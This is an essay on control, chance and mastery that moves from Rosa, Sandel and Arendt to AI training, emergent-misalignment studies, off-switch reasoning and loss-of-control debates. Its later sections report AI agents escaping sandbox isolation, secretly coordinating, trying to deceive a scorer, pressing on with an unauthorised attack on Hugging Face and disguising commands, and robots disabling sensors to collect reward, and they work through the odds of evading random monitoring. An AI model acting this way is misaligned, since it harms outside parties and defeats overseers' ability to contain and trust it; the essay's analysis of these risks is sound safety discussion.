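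Rosa begins his book with a child watching the first snowfall of the year. In that passage, quoted in Seen & Unseen's *Why does snowfall still awe us?*, he calls the snow "an unexpected gift" and says that people cannot manufacture it, force it or even confidently predict it. Ski resorts manufacture snow all winter, and forecasters can usually predict heavy snow a day or two ahead, so most of this is false if taken literally. Rosa knows about snow cannons but thinks the experience would not be the same with them. Christianity Today agrees, giving the hypothetical example of parents in Pasadena who use them to spray flakes past a child's window in July.

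The reason is less clear, but the experience seems to suffer when someone produces it herself or knows she can have it whenever she likes. Surprise cannot be the whole reason, because children who have heard the forecast still run to the window. The reason also cannot be that nobody planned the snow. If the parents hid their snow cannons well, in a town where it sometimes snows, the child would probably be just as happy. Most gifts are planned too, since someone chose and wrapped them.

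This creates a difficulty for Rosa's larger claim. In *Sociologist Hartmut Rosa on control*, an interview with the Dutch university magazine Vox, he draws on Max Weber's observation that people as a group control an underground railway much better than they ever controlled a horse-drawn coach, but a single passenger has no control over the train. Rosa concludes that collective control has grown and individual control has not. If so, even a completely controlled world would be full of things that most people could neither produce nor prevent, because somebody else would be in charge of them. Rosa's fear of a mute world therefore applies best to the people who hold the control, while Lewis's fear applies to everyone else.

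Some of Rosa's examples also fit a different argument, that attempts at control can fail because people try too hard. People who try hard to fall asleep stay awake, and families who plan a perfect Christmas Eve often find it disappointing. If a harmless pill gave insomniacs a good night's sleep, few would complain that sleep had lost its meaning. A football match is a better example for Rosa, because someone who fixed the result would have complete control over it but no real contest left to watch.

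Rosa does not want people to give up control. He says they can resonate only with what is "semicontrollable", so they need some influence over it but not too much. Front Porch Republic quotes his remark that dying of appendicitis for want of medical help "certainly does not deepen one's resonant relationships". He also thinks people can make resonance more likely, though they cannot produce it. He says time pressure is the biggest obstacle to it. A man running for his plane, for example, has to ignore everyone he passes, including someone he might have fallen in love with.

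The idea of resonance gives little practical guidance, since two people who accept it can disagree completely about an event as large as the pandemic lockdowns. Rosa saw the lockdowns as an interruption of the modern drive for control and hoped that they would make room for resonance. The reviewer at Front Porch Republic, who admires his book, thought they were an extreme case of that drive.

Raud objects that Rosa treats modernity and capitalism as nearly the same thing, although the Soviet Union and Mao's China were also obsessed with growth and exceeding production targets. He also doubts that technology is as mute as Rosa suggests. Friends can feel close while watching a film, and in Shinto, the traditional religion of Japan, people can regard machines as sacred. The evidence that control makes people unhappy is thin. D'Ambrosio admits that Rosa has not fully established the link he draws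 between the mute world and depression or burnout. Surveys generally find that people in richer countries, who control far more of their surroundings, are more satisfied with their lives, though these surveys may not measure what Rosa has in mind.

### Children as gifts

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the American philosopher Michael Sandel argues that parents who choose a child's genes for height or musical talent, even by safe methods, give in to a drive to mastery that spoils their relationship with her. He doesn't think the child loses her freedom, because children whose genes come from chance did not choose them either. He thinks parents should want to improve their children's lives but also accept the children they have. He calls this acceptance "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William May.

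He also expects a loss of solidarity. People share the cost of illness partly because they don't know who will fall ill. If one person in ten will need treatment that costs 50,000, a common fund can charge everyone 5,000. If a genetic test identifies that person, the other nine can leave, and the one who stays has to pay the full 50,000. But knowledge breaks up the fund in this example, and genetic control might even save it by preventing the disease. Governments can also make people stay, as they do when they pay for health care from taxes.

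Frances Kamm, another American philosopher, replied to Sandel in 2005. She pointed out that parents who choose a gene may simply want their child to be healthy or clever, and may not want mastery for its own sake. Even if they do, a bad motive does not make an act wrong when there are good reasons for it. Cancer and tornadoes also come unbidden, so coming unbidden is no reason to keep something. She also noted that parents owe acceptance to a particular child, who does not exist before conception.

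I find Kamm's own worry more convincing than Sandel's. Most people can imagine only a few kinds of good life, so parents who designed their children would probably choose from a short list. Chance can produce a kind of talent or character that nobody would have thought to ask for, much as the random search for an antenna produced a shape no engineer would have drawn.

Other philosophers go further in defending enhancement. The Australian Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents who can choose between embryos should pick the one likely to have the best life. In 2006 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a *reversal test* for opponents of enhancement. Someone who thinks raising a trait such as intelligence would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good. If both changes seem bad, they have to explain why the present level is the best.

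The test also applies to chance. Hardly anyone would want to make children's genes more random, for example by raising the mutation rate, so those who oppose making them less random need to explain why the present amount of randomness is right. Sandel can reply that he cares about the parents' attitude, not the amount of chance. But then he has no objection to parents who remove a harmful gene out of ordinary concern.

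### A disease and a friendship

Suppose someone receives two offers. A doctor offers to rid the world of malaria, and a technician offers to guarantee a friendship, using a device that adjusts the friend's brain whenever he starts to lose interest.

Nearly everyone would accept the first offer. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them small children, and nobody would infect a healthy village to give nurses the chance to be devoted and patients the chance to be brave. The second offer is much less attractive. A person who wants a friend wants someone who likes him, and after the first adjustment he would have only the result of the technician's work.

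A friendship needs the friend's affection to come from the friend, but it doesn't need the risk of ending. First Things' *A Critical Theorist Worth Reading* gives a common explanation of the difference, that love means something only if the other person might not return it. This is close, but too strong. A small child's love for her mother is about as certain as anything in human life, and the mother values it no less for that. Now suppose the technician installs the device and it never has to act, because the friend stays loyal for forty years of his own accord. The friendship could not have ended, yet the loyalty was entirely his. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise.

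There would still be good reasons to refuse the idle device. Its owner would no longer have to apologise or keep his promises, and he might soon stop doing either. If the friend found out, he would be right to feel that someone owned him. Lewis would have noticed that the technician is offering power over another person.

This better answers the question about the child's genes. Parents who make their daughter resistant to malaria do not replace anything she would have felt or decided. But if they edit her genes to make her obedient or affectionate, they do to her roughly what the technician offered to do to the friend.

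In *The Fragility of Goodness*, Martha Nussbaum defends the risks of friendship. She argues that love, friendship and political life depend on other people, who can die, change or betray us. In the *Symposium*, Plato describes a way to avoid these risks. A lover learns to see the beauty of one body as the same as the beauty of any other, and climbs from there to beauty itself. He becomes safe from grief because he can replace anyone, but he gives up the love for a particular person that he wanted to protect.

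Nussbaum acknowledges that the risk can do harm. In Euripides' *Hecuba*, the defeated queen of Troy has sent her son to a trusted friend, who murders him for gold. In revenge, she kills the friend's children and blinds him. Nussbaum takes this to show that betrayal can destroy a good character as well as a happy life. In a preface to the 2001 edition, she also stressed that much human vulnerability comes from greed and bad government, and that people should not accept it as fate. Her view therefore doesn't justify leaving malaria alone to preserve human fragility.

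Hannah Arendt, a German-American political theorist, made a related claim about politics in *The Human Condition* (1958). A carpenter knows what table he wants and can break it up if it turns out badly. Someone who acts among other people, for example by founding a party or refusing to give up a seat on a bus, starts something that others will continue in their own ways. She can't foresee where it will lead and can't take it back. Arendt traced this to *natality*, the fact that new people keep coming into the world and that each can begin something new. She thought political philosophers since Plato had tried to escape it by treating politics as a craft. In this model, one person knows what to do and the rest carry it out, which works only if they stop acting for themselves.

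Arendt thought people could limit uncertainty by making promises, which others can rely on. They can also forgive, which frees people from the consequences of acts that nobody can undo. A promise makes the future more predictable without giving anyone control over another person's will, so it provides part of what the technician offered.

Quetelet's steady crime figures seem to count against Arendt, but she was willing to accept facts of this kind. She said that the trouble with theories that treat human behaviour as predictable was not that they were wrong but that they could become true. Unpredictable action sometimes has terrible results, as in 1914, when an assassin in Sarajevo helped to start a world war. Laws and constitutions can limit this damage without telling everyone what to do.

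### When nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, sets aside the problem of who holds power by imagining a well-governed world whose technology is as good as it can get. Machines do every job better than people. People would have plenty of leisure, but Bostrom thinks many leisure activities would lose their point too. Someone who runs to stay fit could take a pill instead. Someone who enjoys choosing furniture could ask a machine that knows her taste better than she does. People could even abolish boredom by altering their brains, but they might still have no reason to be interested in what they did.

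Bostrom thinks a good life would still be possible. People could enjoy pleasure far beyond anything they know now and appreciate beauty. They could also invent purposes, as players do in games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but they choose to hit it there with clubs. Other people can supply purposes too. If a friend wants you to come to her party, sending a machine that dances better would not give her what she wants.

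Rosa could object that a chosen obstacle differs from snow or a friend because the player can remove it whenever she gets tired of it, as a golfer can always pick up the ball. But people can bind themselves, as Odysseus did when he had his men tie him to the mast, and they can bind one another by agreeing on rules.

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a phone can now beat anyone alive. Yet the largest chess website has more than 200 million registered members, and it closes the accounts of players it catches using a computer to choose their moves.

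## AI as a tool of mastery that its makers cannot fully predict

Nick Bostrom's world without work depends on machines that do everything better than people. Some of the people building AI expect much of that world soon. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could do if things go well. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, together forming "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

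His hopes match several entries in the *Magnalia Naturae*, Bacon's list of wonders.

| Bacon's list | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|
| Prolonging life and slowing ageing | A human lifespan of about 150 years |
| Curing diseases that physicians consider incurable | Preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases and eliminating most cancers |
| Changing people's height and features | Control over weight, appearance and reproduction |
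| Raising people's spirits | Curing most mental illness and improving ordinary moods |
| Instruments of war and poison | Military superiority for a coalition of democracies |

Bacon mocked people who promised such things without any way of getting them, but Amodei does describe a way. He thinks that a few major discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that scientists often make them long after they could have. For example, researchers noticed the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. He concludes that more talent would bring such discoveries sooner. Bacon argued similarly from gunpowder, silk and the compass. Amodei also runs a company that needs investors, which gives him a reason to be hopeful in public.

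He does not expect AI to abolish chance. Cells grow at their own speed, people may refuse what AI offers them, and some systems are chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow very fast. If the errors double every day, a forecaster who measures a thousand times more accurately can predict only about ten days further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand.

A trial reported in 2025 shows what AI can already contribute to medicine. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and usually kills people within a few years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target and to design a molecule that blocks it. This shortened the search for a drug, but to find out whether it helped, doctors still had to assign 71 patients at random to the drug or a placebo. Over twelve weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres in the volume of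 air they could breathe out, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20. The groups were small and the trial's main purpose was to check safety, so larger trials are needed to show whether the drug works.

### How developers train a model

Bacon thought people could produce an effect at will only if they knew its cause. AI developers are a partial exception, since they can produce a system that writes good French without knowing how it does so.

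A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. It takes in some text and uses the parameters to calculate how likely each possible next word is. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Developers then improve them by *gradient descent*. A computer measures the error, or *loss*, on some examples, works out for each parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and moves all of them a small step in the helpful direction:

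θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇*L*(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step.

Suppose a model has a single parameter *w* and predicts *y* = *wx*. In its only training example, *x* is 2 and *y* is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the model predicts 2, and the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², is 16. The slope of the error is 4(2*w* − 6), or −16 at this point. With the learning rate η at 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, though nobody programmed that value into the computer.

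Anyone can read off what a model with one parameter has learned, but researchers can so far explain only parts of what a model with billions of parameters does. The training examples also don't settle how a model will behave on other inputs. Suppose a model is trained to give 3 for an input of 1 and 6 for an input of 2. The rules 3*x* and *x*² + 2 both fit these examples, but for an input of 10, the first gives 30 and the second gives 102. More examples would eliminate more candidate rules, but people keep giving finished models inputs that nobody tried during training.

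Developers choose the training examples, the measure of error and how much each training step adjusts the model. Later they often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They don't write the behaviour itself at any stage, so they have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

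### From insecure code to malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training can change a model in ways that have little to do with the task. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*, since alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend.

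*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code in an educational setting. These controls suggest that flawed code alone does not cause the effect. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was giving people dangerous code they had not asked for.

The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that a rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

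Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. In an example from *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. The model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd advice.

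The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score. A score carries much less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training strengthened something the model already contained. They compared 2.1 million patterns of activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and narrowed them down to ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. When the researchers added this "toxic persona" pattern to the original model's activity, its answers became malicious, and when they subtracted it from a misaligned model, the answers improved. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code reversed the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code, bringing its misalignment score to 0%.

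Schreiber and Goldstein doubt that the danger is general. They trained 12 openly available models on secure and on insecure code, each twice with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three more became misaligned in one run but not the other. Misalignment also appeared late in training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment, so a developer who stopped there would lose little. But a developer would have to test for the right kind of misbehaviour to know when to stop, and the researchers already knew what to look for.

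Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data inside the model before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Moving the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the misalignment by about half. They also reject the persona explanation, because they found no such trend when they elicited an evil character by prompting alone.

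Their correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of the model that gave the best result, though the trend held across many layers. The method also ranks the prompts by how badly a model will answer them, so a developer cannot use it to find out whether a new set of training data will cause trouble at all.

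If Li and colleagues are right, emergent misalignment looks like chance mostly because developers lack knowledge, like the lender who did not know when his debtor bought bread. The developers did not intend the result, but it follows regularly from what they did, and research can make it less surprising. The three models that became misaligned in only one run still involve chance in a stricter sense. Because of the cost, a company usually trains a very large model only once, so it never learns how another random seed would have turned out.

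### Wishes, brooms and off-switches

The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He recommended giving such a machine a random element to help it search for solutions. In a 1951 talk, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human beings, who should expect them to take control at some stage.

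In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that learning machines could go beyond their designers' understanding and act too fast for anyone to intervene. He wrote that people who cannot stop a machine once it has started had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Wiener had an example in a draughts program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, which improved by playing and came to beat Samuel. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He was right that the program had no will, but he had given it a method for finding moves, not the moves that beat him.

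Wiener went on to ask in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) whether a creator could lose a game to his own creature, as God might to the Devil in the Book of Job. Adam Elkus, in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, lists the conditions under which a machine can learn to outplay its designer:

- People can know all the legal moves.
- A clear standard scores moves as better or worse.
- The player can adjust its moves to score higher.

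Draughts meets all three, but governing a country does not, because nobody can list the moves or agree on the score. Wiener's game therefore shows that a designer can lose to a machine despite understanding more than it does, but not that a machine could beat people at politics.

Wiener also used stories about wishes, such as Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a novice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. When he chops it in two, both halves fetch water. They are still obeying his original order, although he no longer wants them to.

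Elkus thinks these machines introduce a new kind of contingency that, unlike accidents and natural disasters, comes from "the very efforts humans have devoted to taming chance". This origin is less new than he suggests, since the levees on the Mississippi were also an effort at control that created a hazard. But engineers can calculate how a river presses on a levee, whereas a learning program can try thousands of routes to a high score, including some its designers never considered. Elkus mentions robots that were rewarded for finishing a job and got the reward by disabling the sensors that would have detected more work.

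Elkus also criticizes Wiener's successors. He argues that if they assume an opponent that can foresee every move and escape from any prison, they have already ruled out any defence. He finds Langdon Winner's account of dependence on technology more disturbing because it requires no hostile machine. Computer users, for instance, work around a bug for so long that they forget it is one. Elkus also describes commanders who hand more decisions to machines because earlier machines have helped make the fighting too fast for people.

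I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, explained in 1965 how machines might become far more intelligent than people. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

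Good's argument depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each adds as much as the last, the total grows without limit. Good gave no measurements to show which case is more realistic.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the British computer scientist Stuart Russell blamed Wiener's problem on the usual way of building AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want. He and his colleagues had shown in 2017 why this uncertainty could make a machine let people switch it off.

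Suppose a machine is choosing whether to take an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The owner knows which value is correct, but the machine has only the probabilities.

| The machine's choice | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait and let her decide | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

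The machine does best to wait for its owner's decision, because she will stop the action if it would harm her. A machine that maximises value to her will therefore leave the off switch alone. But if she chose wrongly more than 40% of the time, the machine would do better to act without her. It would also have no reason to wait if it were certain what she wanted, even if it was wrong. In this scheme, the machine's uncertainty about what she wants keeps it under control, so removing all of that uncertainty would make it more dangerous.

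### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, using weaker safeguards than it does for the public. It launched tens of thousands of *agents*, copies of a model that can take actions on a computer. Most were supposed to work alone, each in a *sandbox*, a virtual computer cut off from the internet and from the other sandboxes.

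*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

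Each agent had to prove it had broken into a target program by retrieving a piece of data. The test's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks under discussion on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required data without breaking into anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the data, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

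METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. Either way, the attack was useless to them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and training reinforced this. OpenAI had also trained models to cooperate on some tasks, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks where it had not allowed communication. This resembles emergent misalignment in that training for one situation changed what the models did in others.

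The agents sometimes noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One agent stopped for this reason, but another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

People had several chances to intervene. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. In early July, security staff rebuilt the service the agents were using. The rebuild happened to wipe the agents' message board, which the people in charge did not know existed. Agents set up another one on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. This was only partly a normal accident in Charles Perrow's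 sense, because faults combined in ways that nobody had foreseen, but people had weeks to notice them.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its account. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they say these agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions.

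OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring.

### What counts as losing control

Whether OpenAI lost control in July depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control. The 2025 edition also specified that people would have no clear path to regaining it. In 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues proposed a scale based on the severity and duration of the harm. It runs from deviation, through bounded loss of control, to strict loss of control, which people cannot reverse.

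Chin and colleagues define control in terms of people rather than machines, as the ability to set attainable goals and reach them reliably. In their view, people lose control when they can no longer do this.

| Definition | What people lose | The July incident |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Control over AI systems | Agents escaped control for days, but OpenAI had a way to stop them |
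| Stix and colleagues | Control over AI systems, by degrees | Real harm that did not last, so well short of a strict loss |
| Chin and colleagues | The ability to set and reach their own goals | OpenAI failed to run an isolated test, and Hugging Face failed to protect its servers |

Only the last definition easily describes Hugging Face's loss, because Hugging Face never controlled the agents. That definition also covers cases in which no AI gains control of anything. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with evidence that people have faked with AI. The judges cannot examine it all, so they lose control, as Ashby's law would predict, even though each fake by itself is harmless to them.

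The definition's disadvantage is its breadth. When Air Canada's chatbot offered a discount against company policy, the airline failed to reach one of its goals, so the case counts as a loss of control, as human extinction would. Chin and colleagues answer that control has levels. Air Canada lost control of a discount but not of its business, and people should always ask who has lost control and at what level. This makes the definition workable, but the term "loss of control" alone gives little indication of how worried anyone should be.

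The narrower definitions can leave out a gradual loss of control. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a future in which companies and governments rely less and less on human workers and voters, and so have less reason to serve them. Every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked while most people lost any influence over what happened. The owners would still be in control, as Lewis feared. But people might also keep much of what they care about without directing every machine, just as train passengers reach their destination without driving.

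### Proofs that control is impossible

Several writers have argued that no amount of research could make advanced AI controllable. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, even in principle. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI. He thinks partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake.

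One of his arguments concerns a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys literally, it may brake in the middle of a motorway. It could instead wait for a safe place, or guess that the passenger wants a toilet and drive to one. At the extreme, it ignores orders and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for him. Letting the car use more of its own judgement can protect the passenger from his own mistakes, but it reduces his control. This conflict is real, but it also arises with human taxi drivers, and most passengers are content with one who waits for a safe place to stop.

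Yampolskiy also imagines ordering an AI to "Disobey!", which it cannot obey without disobeying. This shows that nothing can follow every possible order, but it is a weak objection to control in the ordinary sense, which requires only attainable goals.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues offered a more mathematical argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They built on Turing's proof from 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A modern version goes as follows:

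1. Suppose a program called Halts could always decide this correctly.
2. Write another program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, Contrary runs for ever. If it would not, Contrary stops.
3. Give Contrary its own text. It then stops if it runs for ever and runs for ever if it stops.
4. This is a contradiction, so Halts cannot exist.

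Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm. They describe a program that runs a harmless program and then does something terrible if that program stops. Because the new program is harmful only if the original stops, a method that could recognise every harmful program could also determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. They conclude that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because it might run any program.

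The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but people may still be able to tell whether a particular program is safe. For example, a program that adds two numbers and prints the answer will clearly stop. The same reasoning shows that no detector can recognise every program that deletes files, yet programmers can easily write a program that deletes nothing. Yampolskiy grants that people can verify and fully control a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses.

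A checker can also reject any program it cannot prove safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one. In 2009 Australian researchers published a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. They succeeded because they wrote its 8,700 lines of code with the proof in mind, whereas Turing's theorem concerns arbitrary programs.

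A language model is still hard to verify, mainly for reasons other than the one in the proof. A model does a fixed number of calculations for each word it produces, so that step always stops. But nobody can yet define harm precisely enough for a proof that covers everything a model might write or do. Testing cannot replace such a proof, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word prompts.

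Claims of impossibility also need strong support because they cover every method anyone might invent. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher later known for his pessimism about AI, who compared such claims to saying that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine. But nobody has produced a working method that would refute Yampolskiy, and a developer who cannot prove a system safe still has to decide whether to run it.

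OpenAI's sandboxes failed for a much simpler reason than Turing's theorem. The agents shared a service for installing software, and, as METR understands it, nobody had designed that service to stop them from communicating.

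## What the history of mastery shows about fears of losing control of AI

A developer who cannot prove that an AI system is safe can run it anyway, wait, or give up. People who argue over this choice often appeal to the history of earlier machines, but they draw opposite lessons from it, partly because they mean different things by "control".

Suppose a woman lets an AI system manage her savings. She controls the system if she can check what it does, correct it and switch it off. She controls her own future if she can still decide where to live and when to retire, even if she doesn't know how the system picks shares. She would control everything only if she could also prevent a stock market crash and stop her grandchildren from wasting the money. Even if the system followed her instructions perfectly, she could still lose control of her future, for example if other companies' AI made her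 job unnecessary and her savings ran out.

### An old fear

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote to a newspaper that machines were evolving much faster than animals and turning people into their servants. He proposed destroying them all. The country in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) gets rid of most of its machines for the same reason. When Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, he mentioned *Erewhon*.

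Machines have not enslaved anybody since Butler's letter, which is one reason to stay calm. But he was partly right that people would come to depend on them. A country that destroyed its power stations and fertiliser factories today would starve, so people can no longer destroy their machines as he recommended, a situation Langdon Winner would have called drift.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, turns the old worry into an argument about institutions by describing a future in which companies and governments stop needing people. A king who wanted a bigger army had to keep enough peasants alive and willing to fight, but a government whose machines do the fighting can neglect its citizens without weakening itself. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a hostile system. People's economic and political losses also reinforce each other. A company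 that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying for more automation, and workers whose taxes the government no longer needs have less power to stop it.

Oil states give some idea of how this might work. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs little from taxpayers, and political scientists have found that such governments are, on average, slower to become democratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So it may matter a great deal whether a country builds strong institutions before its government stops needing its people.

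*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit's scenario, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crash, a war over chip factories or an angry electorate could interrupt that progress. This is a fair objection to the scenario as a forecast, but it offers less reassurance, because an interruption helps only if people use it to regain influence. During recessions, for example, firms have often automated routine jobs and not rehired the workers afterwards.

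Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are calmer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors instead of one central shaft and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI about as slowly. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change things, which depends on what people let it do. They recommend familiar safeguards, such as restricting a program's access and keeping records of what it does. They oppose confining AI to a few companies because this would concentrate power and leave everyone else less prepared.

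This fits much of the history of technology but fits AI companies badly. They can adopt their own tools the day they finish them, and Dario Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026 mainly because it helps build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also did not depend on adoption. The agents used the existing internet and took access that nobody had meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the safeguards they recommend would have stopped the attack, which is probably true, but OpenAI knew about such safeguards and still failed to apply them.

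### An opponent instead of a river

At Old River, the current dug a hole under the Low Sill, and the engineers could see it with a camera. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think advanced AI would be a very different problem, because it could understand the people trying to control it and work against them.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that because developers train AI models instead of writing their behaviour directly, they cannot choose the models' goals precisely. It compares training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who had many children but produced people who invented contraceptives. Almost any strange goal would be easier for a machine to achieve if it had more energy and materials and nobody could switch it off. On this argument, a machine much cleverer than people would win a conflict with them. Developers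 can practise on weaker systems, but they cannot find out whether their methods work on a system able to kill everyone until one exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares use examples from the history of engineering, including space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch, and the Chernobyl reactor, where the power rose too fast for the operators to stop it. They think AI combines these difficulties with an intelligent opponent.

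Random checks can work even against a clever opponent. Suppose a building has nine doors and three guards. A burglar who picks a door at random meets a guard a third of the time, but one who can see where the guards are standing never does. If the guards choose their doors at random every night and he cannot see them, they catch him a third of the time however clever he is. Developers can use chance against an AI system too. If they closely inspect a random tenth of its actions and it needs 30 forbidden steps to do serious harm, its chance of escaping notice is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it needs only one step, its chance is 90%. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a forbidden step when they see one, which becomes doubtful if the system is much cleverer than they are.

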